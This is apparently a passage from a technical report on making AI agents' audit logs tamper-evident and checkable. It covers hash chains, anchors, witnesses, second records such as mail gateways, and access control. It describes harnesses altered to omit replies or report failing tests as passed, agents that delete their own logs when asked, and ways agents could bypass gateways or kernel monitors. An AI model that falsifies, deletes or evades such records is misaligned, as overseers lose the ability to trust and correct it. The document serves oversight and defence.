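An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the log with a given root. For e6, it consists of L5 and D. The auditor hashes e6 to get L6, combines L5 with L6 to get C, combines D with C and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. She learns nothing about the text of the other five entries. The proof for e2 takes three hashes (L1, B and C), and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for any entry in a log of a million takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

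A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains every entry of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor received the root H(A, L3) on Monday evening, when the log had three entries. On Thursday, the firm gives her the new root and the hashes A, L3, L4 and C. She first combines A and L3 and checks that they give Monday's root. Then she computes B from L3 and L4, D from A and B, and the new root from D and C. If both roots match, e1 to e3 haven't changed since Monday. An insider who had rewritten e2 would need a value of A that fitted both the old root and the new one, which they could find only by breaking the hash function.

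Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind for a log whose keeper nobody trusts. Whenever an auditor asks, the keeper must prove that individual events are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, cites their figure of 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. In their slides, Crosby and Wallach report that the system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second, so even in 2009 it was fast enough for logs the size of one agent's. They assume that nobody can tell when the keeper turns dishonest. Auditors therefore have to keep asking for proofs, because a log that nobody checks is no better protected than an ordinary file.

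The best-known use of the method is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to decide which cryptographic key belongs to which website, and a certificate issued to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the site. Public Merkle logs now record the certificates, so site owners can look for any they didn't order. *Right to History* says these logs protect billions of certificates, so the method works at scale.

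Small choices in building the tree can still cause problems. Six entries don't fill a complete binary tree, and programs handle the gap in different ways. Bindschaedler and colleagues' program duplicates the last leaf. If Thursday's three entries form one batch, the program computes H(H(L4, L5), H(L6, L6)). A batch of four entries in which e6 appears twice has the same root, so a checkpoint would match both a log with one email and a log with two.

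The damage in this case is limited because each record has a sequence number. A verifier that checks these numbers would reject an exact copy of e6, but one that checks only the Merkle proof would miss it. Certificate Transparency avoids the ambiguity by passing an unpaired hash up the tree unchanged and including the number of entries in every checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues could adopt both fixes without changing the rest of their design.

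### Whom each outside anchor requires one to trust

A firm can show different readers different versions of the same log, each of which passes all of these checks. This is called equivocation. Suppose the firm shows a regulator the real e6 and shows the injured customer a version in which the email went to a colleague. Both logs have valid chains, trees and signatures, so the regulator and the customer can discover the equivocation only by comparing what they received. Consistency proofs rule out a fork only along the series of checkpoints that one reader has seen, so *Right to History* overstates what they do when it says they guarantee that a log has not forked.

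*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out that an append-only log run within an operator's own systems may provide evidence of tampering, but the reader still has to trust the operator. An anchor puts a copy of the checkpoint outside those systems, and the kinds of anchor differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust instead.

| Anchor | Whom the reader must trust | Can the keeper show two versions? |
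|---|---|---|
| Signed digest (the keeper signs the latest hash and sends it out) | Whoever holds the signing key | Yes, unless readers compare digests |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Yes, the authority will stamp both |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or people who check it | Both versions become visible to a reader who searches the log |
| Independent witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Only if enough witnesses sign both |
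| Public blockchain | The network, and the source that names the keeper's account | Conflicting versions under one account are visible to everyone |

A hash chain fixes the order of entries but does not establish when they were written. In *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that*, Sahir set every timestamp in an agent's log to 1 January 2020, and the log's own verifier still reported the file as intact. The source is only a developer's blog post, but the result is what one would expect from a hash chain. A timestamping authority solves this problem. If it stamps the hash of e6 at 16:13 on Thursday, the firm cannot have invented the entry on Friday. But the firm could have prepared two versions by 16:13 and had both stamped, because the authority receives only hashes. *NovaFabric* combines such a timestamp with a Merkle log for each customer of the service.

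A transparency log is a public append-only log run by a separate operator, who returns a receipt for each item. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, gives such a log a central role. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that once the operator has issued a receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed or show an auditor an inconsistent history. This holds if the operator behaves correctly, but they don't rely on that. They advise firms that fear a compromised operator to register their records with several services and check that the services agree.

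Witnesses are another check on a log's operator. A further draft on the IETF's website describes a witness that regularly fetches the latest checkpoint, checks a consistency proof against the last checkpoint it saw, countersigns the new one and publishes the signature where the operator cannot write. According to the draft, a rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes. This is true of history that all the witnesses have already seen, provided that readers consult an honest one. But each witness compares the log only with its own earlier view, so an operator could show some witnesses one branch and the rest another from the beginning, and each witness would find its own branch consistent.

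Readers can close this gap by requiring several signatures on the same checkpoint. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, any two groups of signers share at least one witness, and an honest witness would refuse to sign both branches. In general, if there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to maintain two branches. Raising the minimum from three to four raises that number from one to three, but readers then can't accept new checkpoints when two witnesses are offline. This protection assumes that the witnesses are independent, so five witnesses run by the firm's own subsidiaries would add none.

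Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for public blockchains mainly because nobody has to agree in advance on whose server to use. They accept that a reader must still learn which account belongs to the firm, for example from a signed statement. This brings back part of the problem, because if the firm names one account to the regulator and another to the customer, each can verify a different log. If both use the same account, the earlier anchor counts and a later conflicting one is evidence of misconduct.

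Anchoring also reveals a little about the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering even a bare hash discloses that an interaction took place and when. If a firm publishes one anchor for every hundred actions, a competitor can count the anchors to estimate how many actions its agents take. Publishing anchors on a fixed schedule reveals less.

A firm would get most of the benefit at almost no cost by emailing its regular auditor the latest hash and entry count every hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues largely agree. They think hash chains on write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already chosen an auditor. The blockchain is for parties that never agreed on an auditor, such as two companies whose agents met online and caused a loss.

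### What the tests of Agent Flight Recorder measured

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these techniques. It chains the entries and groups every hundred into a batch, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch. At the end of each epoch, it computes a Merkle root and hashes it with the previous epoch's result, so deleting a whole epoch leaves the next one pointing to a result that no longer exists. The recorder then sends the 32-byte result to a public blockchain.

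The researchers tested the design on up to 10,000 program-generated events covering eight kinds of tool call. They added one layer at a time, each time measuring the overhead and the share of simulated attacks that a verifier detected.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits or deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
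| With structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchors | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A firm that already keeps a plain log would add about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. A call to a language model takes far longer. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch takes about 30 milliseconds, and a real deployment could submit it in the background. A replay of 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs showed a similar pattern, though the sample is very small.

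Bindschaedler and colleagues do not say whether their simulated attacker recomputed the later hashes after changing an entry, but the results imply that it did not. A chain without anchors detects nothing if the attacker rebuilds it, and here it detected edits at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed only the last entry, which has no successor to contain its hash. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on which positions were tested. If the same attacker had picked one of the 10,000 entries at random, the chain would have exposed the edit 99.99% of the time.

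Adding Merkle trees closed the gap at the last entry because the recorder had already saved a hash of that entry when it sealed the epoch. Without anchors, those saved hashes remain under the firm's control, so an attacker who can rewrite the log could presumably rebuild them too. The 10,000 events also divide evenly into epochs of 100, so every entry was in a sealed epoch by the time of the attack. In a log of 10,050 events, no anchor would have covered the last 50.

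The fork test comes closest to simulating a competent attacker. The researchers recorded a second, internally valid branch with a separate recorder and presented it as the real log. The verifier accepted the branch every time without anchors, but with them it rejected the branch at all ten points where the researchers had forked the log. This result supports anchoring, although it was almost inevitable because a different epoch produces a different root. The test shows that the software works, but not how often a firm would catch a real attacker.

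The researchers projected the cost by measuring the computation needed for 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. With one anchor per 100 events, recording 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network that bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, anchoring every 100 events leaves a compromise window of 100 seconds. Anchoring every ten events would shorten the window to ten seconds and raise the cost on the bundling network to $22.95.

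Many agents produce far fewer than one event per second. The example log has six entries in four days, so a recorder that waits for a hundred entries would not have anchored any of them, and an insider could have rewritten e2 with no anchor to reveal the change. A time limit would fix this. At the same assumed prices, an anchor every ten minutes would cost about $121 a year, however few events there were. The firm could also delay its anchors deliberately, and Bindschaedler and colleagues admit that someone has to watch for this.

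The results show that some outside anchor is necessary to detect forks, but not that it has to be a blockchain, because the experiments did not test signed digests or a timestamping authority as alternatives.

### Draft formats and false alarms

Several people are trying to standardise agent logs so that an auditor can check records from different vendors with the same software. The IETF drafts are still proposals. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. Sharif's newest version expires in February 2027, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's in March.

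For systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's August revision requires the recorder to write an entry before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending an email, and another afterwards with the result. The earlier version allowed the whole log to be written after the fact, but such a log can't show that anyone checked the email before it was sent.

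In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) put a digital signature on the record of a whole conversation, including the model's reasoning where available. In their slides for an IETF meeting, they promise "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature can't prove this, because it covers only the entries that the harness wrote.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages the log, its signature and a program to verify them in one file. This makes checking easy, but someone who forges the log can also replace the program with one that always reports success. A careful reader would use her own copy of the program.

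A more specific weakness in Sharif's draft is that an insider can disguise an unauthorised deletion as a privacy erasure. When a firm has to erase an entry for privacy reasons, it replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that contains the original hash, and the verifier accepts the resulting break in the chain. An insider could replace e2 with a tombstone that cites a privacy request, copying e2's original hash from e3. No later entry would change, so even an outside checkpoint would still match. The draft keeps the old signature, which no longer fits the new text, and does not require a new one. A reader would see that an entry had been removed but couldn't tell whether anyone had authorised it. Requiring a signed deletion order as a new entry at the end of the log would help.

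Ordinary software updates can also break a chain. The PyPI page for *waxseal*, a logging library for agents, describes a production system that added fields to the data it hashed without recording which version of the rule applied to which entries. Every old entry then failed verification. This is the library author's own account, but it is plausible. Adding even an empty "region" field to all six of the firm's entries would change all six hashes.

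Sharif requires verifiers to report every such failure as a critical integrity error, so an upgrade would set off the same alarm as an attack. Staff who have seen thousands of alarms after an upgrade may ignore the next one, and an insider could make his edit during a migration. *waxseal* labels each entry with the rule used to hash it and checks old entries under their original rule. Two programs must also encode the same entry as the same bytes, because 1 and 1.0 may mean the same number but have different hashes. Sharif prescribes a fixed encoding for this reason, and Bindschaedler and colleagues prescribe a different fixed encoding.

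Agents that work in parallel cause a similar problem. If two of them write at once, both new entries may link to the same previous entry, and the verifier finds an accidental break in the chain. Agent Flight Recorder passes all entries through a single writer, while Sharif gives each parallel branch its own session.

### After a break-in, and outside the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that no anchor can make new entries true once an intruder controls the machine. If he takes over just after e5, he can write an e6 with a colleague's address in it. The entry will have the right hash and a valid code, and the next checkpoint will include it, which would make the false entry look more credible in a later dispute. The firm therefore has to establish when the break-in happened. If it learns on Friday that an intruder had been on the machine since Wednesday, a checkpoint from Monday evening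 is still good evidence for e1 to e3, but everything from Thursday is suspect.

They concede that their design can reveal a missing epoch but not an event that never entered one. Sequence numbers don't help, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. For future work, they suggest putting the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running. That would make the recorder harder to switch off, but an agent with another route to the mail server could still bypass it.

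Certificate Transparency discourages omissions with an outside check that agent logs mostly lack. Major browsers reject a certificate that comes without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. The equivalent here would be a mail server that refused to deliver the report until it received proof that e6 was in the log. The harness could then no longer omit e6 and still send the email, but only because a system outside its control checked the proof.

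## The case for a second record that the agent's software does not write

If the mail server accepts unlogged messages, the harness can send the report on Thursday without writing e6. The log then ends with e5, whose hash is a913, and passes every cryptographic check. Each entry contains the correct hash of the one before. The 17:00 checkpoint records "five entries, last hash a913", which matches the file. A proof of consistency with Monday's root succeeds because e1 to e3 haven't changed. If the machine later writes an idle entry, it uses the expected key, k6. A checkpoint at six entries would expose an intruder who deleted e6 afterwards, but there is no such checkpoint here because e6 was never written.

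Supporters of a second record conclude that another system, outside the control of the agent and its harness, must also record the email. For e6, that system could be the firm's mail gateway, the server that passes on outgoing email.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao's proof about missing approvals assumes a simple model of an audit. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records, may sign them, and can leave actions out. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.

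Suppose the firm claims that every email the agent sent outside the firm on Thursday had a grant, meaning a permission that a person approved and a separate authorisation server recorded. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. Two histories of Thursday are possible:

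| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Drafted the report and stopped | Drafted the report and emailed it outside without a grant |
| The claim | True (it sent nothing) | False |
| Agent's log | e1 to e5 | e1 to e5 |
| Mail gateway's log | No delivery | One delivery |

A rule that uses only the agent's log must give the same verdict in both histories. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

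The same construction works for any log. If the claim is true in some history, adding one unapproved email that the agent omits from the log makes the claim false but leaves the log unchanged. A sound rule that uses only the audited party's records can therefore never support the claim. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted. The same problem applies to approvals. If only the agent's own chat window recorded the click on "Confirm", the log could be identical even if r.mora clicked nothing.

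The claim is much easier to refute than to support. If the gateway recorded the agent sending e6, and the authorisation server's log is complete and contains no grant for that email, the claim is false however many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires records that would have shown any violating email. Such records are necessary, but Zhao notes that sufficiency needs more, such as a gateway that no email can bypass.

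The proof follows almost directly from the assumptions, so there is little to dispute. It is useful because it shows that better cryptography won't close this gap. It does not establish how often real second writers meet the assumptions, and Zhao did not test the method on real records.

Financial auditors similarly look for items missing from a company's books by starting from outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and tracing it into the books. By default, there is no equivalent outside evidence to check an agent's log against.

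The argument extends Auditable Agents, an earlier framework by some of the same researchers that judges one action at a time. Its criteria include how much of an agent's activity an auditor can recover, whether approvals have their own entries, whether a policy is precise enough to check, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The grades for tamper resistance are, from lowest to highest, none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A signed log without e6 would get the top grade even though it would not show that an email left the firm.

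### What readers notice in an altered record

Dai and colleagues used a benchmark called Hearsay to test whether a careful reader could still spot a gap that no formal rule can prove. Even the best three of the sixteen frameworks they audited kept only an append-only log that the harness itself wrote, so a reader had no second record to check it against.

The benchmark ran each of five coding-agent harnesses twice on each of fourteen tasks, for at most seven minutes per run. Eight tasks re-create failures from production incidents, and six come from a public set of real software bugs. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated these with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84 runs.

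In the first set of runs, three language models named the software fault in 74% to 91% of cases when they read the records, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But the models overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points compared with a mechanical check.

The researchers then copied 115 records, removing, changing or adding one item in each copy. They showed readers one copy at a time and asked whether anyone had altered it.

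| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues summarise this by saying that the best reader detects only half of the alterations. Gemini detected 85%, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. The difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is almost the same for Gemini (43 points) and Claude (44), but Claude's lower false-alarm rate matters more when tampering is rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, about 9% of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with 2% of Gemini's. These rates apply to careful forgeries, because the researchers had revised their alterations until a strong model could no longer reliably tell which of two copies was altered.

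Omissions were the hardest to notice. In a separate test, the researchers asked two of the models whether a record was faithful to its run. Claude called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected honest records more often than those with a missing reply. Claude flagged all 14 records that contained an invented sentence, perhaps because an added sentence gives the reader something to doubt. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, but it also flagged 11 of 14 honest records, so it could not tell the two apart.

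### What an outside ledger added

The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. One part logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged the processes that started and the files that changed. Two mechanical checks compared the ledger with the harness's record. The first looked for text in the ledger that was missing from the record, which points to an omission. The second looked for text in the record that was not in the ledger, which points to a fabrication or a rewrite.

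Zhao cites a result from an earlier version of the work, in which a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 injected faults and an outside log flagged all 28. The current version gives the same counts. The researchers made one harness, aider, write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a claim that all the tests had passed. The result covers only one harness and two kinds of falsehood. The chain also could not have flagged these faults, because it hashed whatever the harness wrote.

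Harder tests followed, in which the checks had to find unfamiliar alterations.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First runs, with matching rules written on the same records | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Runs with a second model, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Runs with a third model, rules fixed beforehand, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
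| Same rules, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last two rows are the best evidence because nobody could adjust the rules after seeing the records. No false flags in 140 records is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. The zeros also cover only text that the record added or changed. The check for missing text reported 21 of the same 140 records, 15 because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls and six because another harness had shortened long file contents. Those differences are real, but a firm would have to investigate them to rule out tampering.

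The researchers then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger. In the six-entry log, a harness could exploit this by copying a real "Confirm" from one email to another. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry support only one item, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

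In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The other part of the ledger had logged the process's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 runs where the harness changed the result.

Giving models the ledger to read hardly helped them name faults. In the first set of runs, the share they named changed by about two percentage points at most, so the gain came from comparing the records mechanically. These results all come from short coding runs under an operator that the researchers assumed to be honest. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test on office agents that send email or carry notes from one session to another.

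### Where a second writer can sit

A second writer can record only the activity that passes the point where it runs. The table shows how much of the six entries each kind of second writer could record. A tool gateway is a program that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools.

| Recording point | What it could record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | All six entries, including approvals | Anything it fails to write |
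| Tool gateway | The file read in e2 and the email in e6, if both tools go through it | Built-in tools that take another route; most of the drafting in e5 |
| Operating-system kernel | File reads and writes behind e2 to e4, on the same machine | What the text means; work on remote services |
| Model interface | The user's request, the forecast as the model received it, the note, the draft and the requested email | Whether the email actually left; a last result that never goes back to the model |
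| Receiving service, such as the mail gateway | Delivery of e6, with its recipient and attachment | e1 to e5; anything sent through another service |

No single point outside the agent's software covers the whole example, so *HANSARD* places witnesses at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each witness numbers its entries separately for every channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only on channels that have a witness, a limit stated in the design's description. The five points don't include loading a note, as in e4, though the note's text would appear in the next model call.

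The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles file access and new processes, so a recorder there doesn't depend on the harness's cooperation. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, attach small monitoring programs to the Linux kernel, which follow the agent's influence by passing on a mark:

- a process that the agent starts inherits its mark;
- a file receives the mark when a marked process writes to it;
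- an unmarked process receives the mark when it reads a marked file;
- when a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. Langfuse records what the agent application reports, and its trace ended inside that application. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two software versions and two processor types. It slowed the test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. The researchers designed the chain in advance and never varied it, so the results show that the tool is repeatable but give little evidence of how well it would work with an unfamiliar agent.

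In the example, this recorder would help most between e3 and e4. The memory file would be marked on Monday, and a separate process that read it on Thursday would inherit the mark. But the marks are held in working memory and disappear if the machine restarts or runs short of memory. In the test, the delayed read came just over a minute after the start, not three days later. None of the four rules covers e2, where a marked agent reads an unmarked file. The recorder would also miss e6, because it doesn't track network connections, and it misses some faster ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file directly into memory. A mark also doesn't prove that any text moved, because a parent process gets one even if it ignored everything its child did.

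Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has no control over the kernel. That assumption may not hold, because METR reported that agents gained administrator rights on a cluster in July 2026.

### Reconciling the two records

Having a second record achieves nothing until somebody compares it with the first. The comparison has to go in both directions, since each direction finds a different fault. The following procedure combines Zhao's audit method with the precautions that the Hearsay tests suggest:

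1. Fix the claim before opening any record, including the actions and period it covers, the fields that must agree and what counts as a match.
2. Check that the second record is complete for the period by looking for outages and missing sequence numbers.
3. Convert both records to the same form, with the same time zone, address format and method of computing fingerprints.
4. Pair the entries by a shared identifier. If there is none, use recipient, fingerprint and time together, and use each entry only once.
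5. Go through the gateway's deliveries. One without an entry in the agent's log is a possible omission.
6. Go through the sent emails in the agent's log. One without a delivery is a possible fabrication, unless the sending failed.
7. Compare the fields of each pair. Different recipients point to a rewrite.
8. Remove differences that the rules had exempted in advance. If another record could explain what remains, report it as undecidable and name that record.

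The table applies the procedure to five invented versions of Thursday's log. In each, the mail gateway recorded one delivery at 16:12:41 to the outside address, with the report's fingerprint.

| Agent's log | Gateway to log | Log to gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Delivery matches e6 | e6 matches the delivery | Both agree that the agent sent the email |
| e6 never written | Delivery has no entry | Nothing unmatched | Omission |
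| Recipient in e6 changed to a colleague | Time and fingerprint match, recipient differs | Same mismatch | Rewrite |
| Extra e7 added, an email asking the recipient to delete the report | Delivery matches e6 | e7 has no delivery | Fabrication or failed sending |
| e2 missing | Delivery matches e6 | e6 matches the delivery | Nothing, because the gateway never handled the forecast |

No cryptographic check caught the case in the second row. For the case in the last row, a different system would have to write the second record. The file server's access log could show that the agent opened the forecast, and a copy of Monday's model traffic could show that its text was in a prompt.

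Establishing approval requires a third record, because a match between e6 and the delivery doesn't show it. In Zhao's example of an email that did follow the policy, the authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. Both records gave the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. For e6, the server's log would have to show a similar approval before 16:12:40.

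Real records rarely line up so neatly. e6 includes no identifier that the mail gateway would also have, so the auditor has to match the records by recipient, fingerprint and time. That works for one report, but if the agent sent the same file to the same address twice within a minute, the auditor couldn't tell which delivery an entry described. If the gateway adds a footer to the attachment before computing its fingerprint, the fingerprints won't match even when both records describe the same email. Zhao recommends giving every send an identifier that both records keep, which takes little work for new emails but doesn't help with old ones.

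Shared accounts cause another mismatch. In the same paper's example, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The firm can't tell which happened until another record shows which program sent the email. If the firm gave the agent its own account, or had the gateway record the sending program, it could rule out r.mora as the sender of e6.

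Dai and colleagues controlled both records but still had trouble with formats. Their script for one harness searched a text export that encoded every message twice, and it found only three of eight omissions. After decoding, the same check found all eight. They reported both counts and recorded their prediction as missed. A firm whose software changes format every few months is likely to have similar trouble.

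### When the second writer is wrong, or never sees the action

The proof assumes that independent writers are accurate, but making them accurate takes some work. One run in Hearsay contained 4.5 million null characters, which crashed both programs that wrote the ledger. The researchers changed the programs and rebuilt that run's ledger from files on disk. The ledger's parser also failed on some malformed tool calls that one harness had repaired and kept. Without an exemption, the comparison would have treated those calls as invented by the harness.

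Errors in the gateway's record matter more because one exception is enough to refute a claim. The gateway can hide a violation by missing a delivery, or it can attribute a colleague's email to the agent and make it look as if a firm with all its approvals in order had committed a violation. An auditor who finds a single unmatched delivery should therefore confirm it in another record, such as the sending program's connection log, before reporting a violation.

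Bypassing the gateway is a bigger threat than error. If the agent can connect to a different mail service, the firm's gateway has nothing to record, and the auditor again can't distinguish between two histories that leave the same records. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed authorisation gateway, explicitly governs only the tools routed through it. One of its countermeasures puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. A stronger one keeps passwords and access keys on the gateway. The agent names a placeholder for its mail password, and the gateway inserts the real password only after authorising the call. Both are worth having, because withholding passwords doesn't stop an agent from posting the report to a website that doesn't require one.

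Dai and colleagues enforced a similar restriction in the 84 runs with the third model. The harness could reach the outside only through the logging program, no other connection succeeded, and all 708 calls to the model completed. This is good evidence that ordinary work can continue under such a restriction, but weak evidence that the restriction would stop an agent determined to get around it, since these agents were fixing code and had little reason to look for a way out.

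The gateway could also let an action through and then fail to log it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this by having the gateway commit evidence to an append-only store and deny the action if it can't reach the store. Under that rule, the agent could not send the report while the store was down. An outage would stop the agent's work, and anyone able to block access to the store could stop it too. The delay seems acceptable for an external email, but a firm might choose differently for an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running.

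### What an attested gateway would add

Remote attestation lets an outsider check whether the firm's gateway is running the software the firm describes. As a machine starts, a security chip builds up a fingerprint of the software that loads. On request, the chip signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. A verifier then compares the fingerprint with the value expected for the approved software.

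Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ties such a signed statement to a single action by including a hash of the action's recorded outcome. He tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected software, fresh random number | Accepted |
| Different fingerprint in place of the approved model's | Mismatch reported |
| Old statement presented against a new random number | Rejected as stale |
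| False outcome presented with a genuine statement | Rejected |

The protocol worked as designed, but the test used a software emulation of the chip, an invented action record and a minimal program in place of a full verifier. Sokolov presents the test as a demonstration of feasibility and makes no claim about real hardware.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a related system that handles all of an agent's inputs and outputs, and any tool calls. A wrapper program runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor. With each reply, the user gets a signed statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a hash of the input and reply. The user can check that a known, public safety program handled the exchange, while the developer keeps the agent private.

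For e6, attestation could show a regulator that an approved version of the gateway software wrote the delivery record, so the firm could no longer secretly run a version that skips certain recipients. This would improve on the Hearsay ledger, which depends on an honest operator.

Attestation would not show that every email went through the gateway, since its statements would still verify if the harness used another route. It also would not prove that the gateway program is free of mistakes, that anyone approved the email, or that the forecast figures were true. Sokolov also acknowledges that attestation moves trust to the chip's manufacturer and the verifier.

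### Cost, private data and collusion

Running a second writer takes little computing power. The logging program in Hearsay typically delayed a model call by about a thousandth of a second. In the 84 runs with the third model, the ledger as built took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version, but it needed only 1.08 times as much. The main burden is probably on people, who have to write matching rules for each log format and investigate any records the rules can't account for. In one test, there were 37 such honest records out of 115 before the researchers added exemptions.

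Duplicated private data is a more serious objection, and the answer depends on where the second writer is placed. Zhao would have the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For e6, these are the sending program, recipient, attachment fingerprint, time and shared identifier, so the mail gateway needn't store the report. A log of model traffic is much more invasive because it contains the whole forecast from e2. A firm could store only a fingerprint of each message, which would still allow exact matching. But it could no longer recognise text that the harness had shortened or reformatted, so false alarms would probably rise.

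Collusion is hardest to rule out when one firm runs both writers. Zhao counts the mail gateway as independent if another team runs it. That separation may satisfy the firm's own board, since the agent's developers would need help from the IT department to hide e6. A customer who suspects the firm has less reason to trust it, because both teams answer to the same management.

The company that serves the model can provide a copy that the firm doesn't control. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the valid runs with the third model, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A provider's copy shows what the model wrote, but not whether the mail server accepted the message. The provider isn't neutral either if the firm blames it for the leak, though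 a record that both sides agree on would be hard to dispute.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an action sign a receipt for it. In some existing schemes that the paper reviews, a program on the operator's side signs the receipts, which gives an outsider much less protection. A signature from the receiving mail server would be good evidence that the email arrived, even if both of the firm's teams denied it. The firm would need a copy of the receipt that did not pass through the harness, because the harness could drop the receipt just as it dropped e6. If the address belongs to the competitor who wanted the forecast, the server's owner has a strong reason not to sign.

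## The case for strict access control: who may write, read and administer the log

Suppose someone deletes the whole log on Friday. The firm can demonstrate the deletion, because the auditor's checkpoint still proves that the log had six entries. The mail gateway's record also still shows an email leaving the firm. But the firm can't recover e2 to e5 or the account of where the report's figures came from, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text behind it.

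Supporters of strict access control prefer to prevent records from being deleted. They would divide the powers over a log among several programs and people, so that none of them could both cause harm and delete the record of it. They think this ordinary separation of powers would prevent most log failures. That proportion is a guess, because nobody has counted how often agent logs fail or why, but recent tests show how easily logs disappear when powers are not separated.

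### Agents that delete their logs on request

An operating system's kernel enforces its rules on file access whatever a user does. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need the same arrangement, with the model as the untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. In many current agents, the model's decisions, the tools, the memory and file access all run with the same permissions, so a tool that can edit the user's spreadsheet can also edit the log.

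The researchers tested four popular agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw (a security-focused rewrite), Nanobot (a deliberately small agent) and NemoClaw (OpenClaw inside a protective container). They reset each agent's virtual machine before every test and monitored the agent's actions from the kernel. In one test, they gave the agent a secret, which ended up in its session log, then told it in a chat message to delete the log's contents. Every agent except Nanobot deleted them. A request to delete the separate audit log also worked on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, the only agents to which that test applied.

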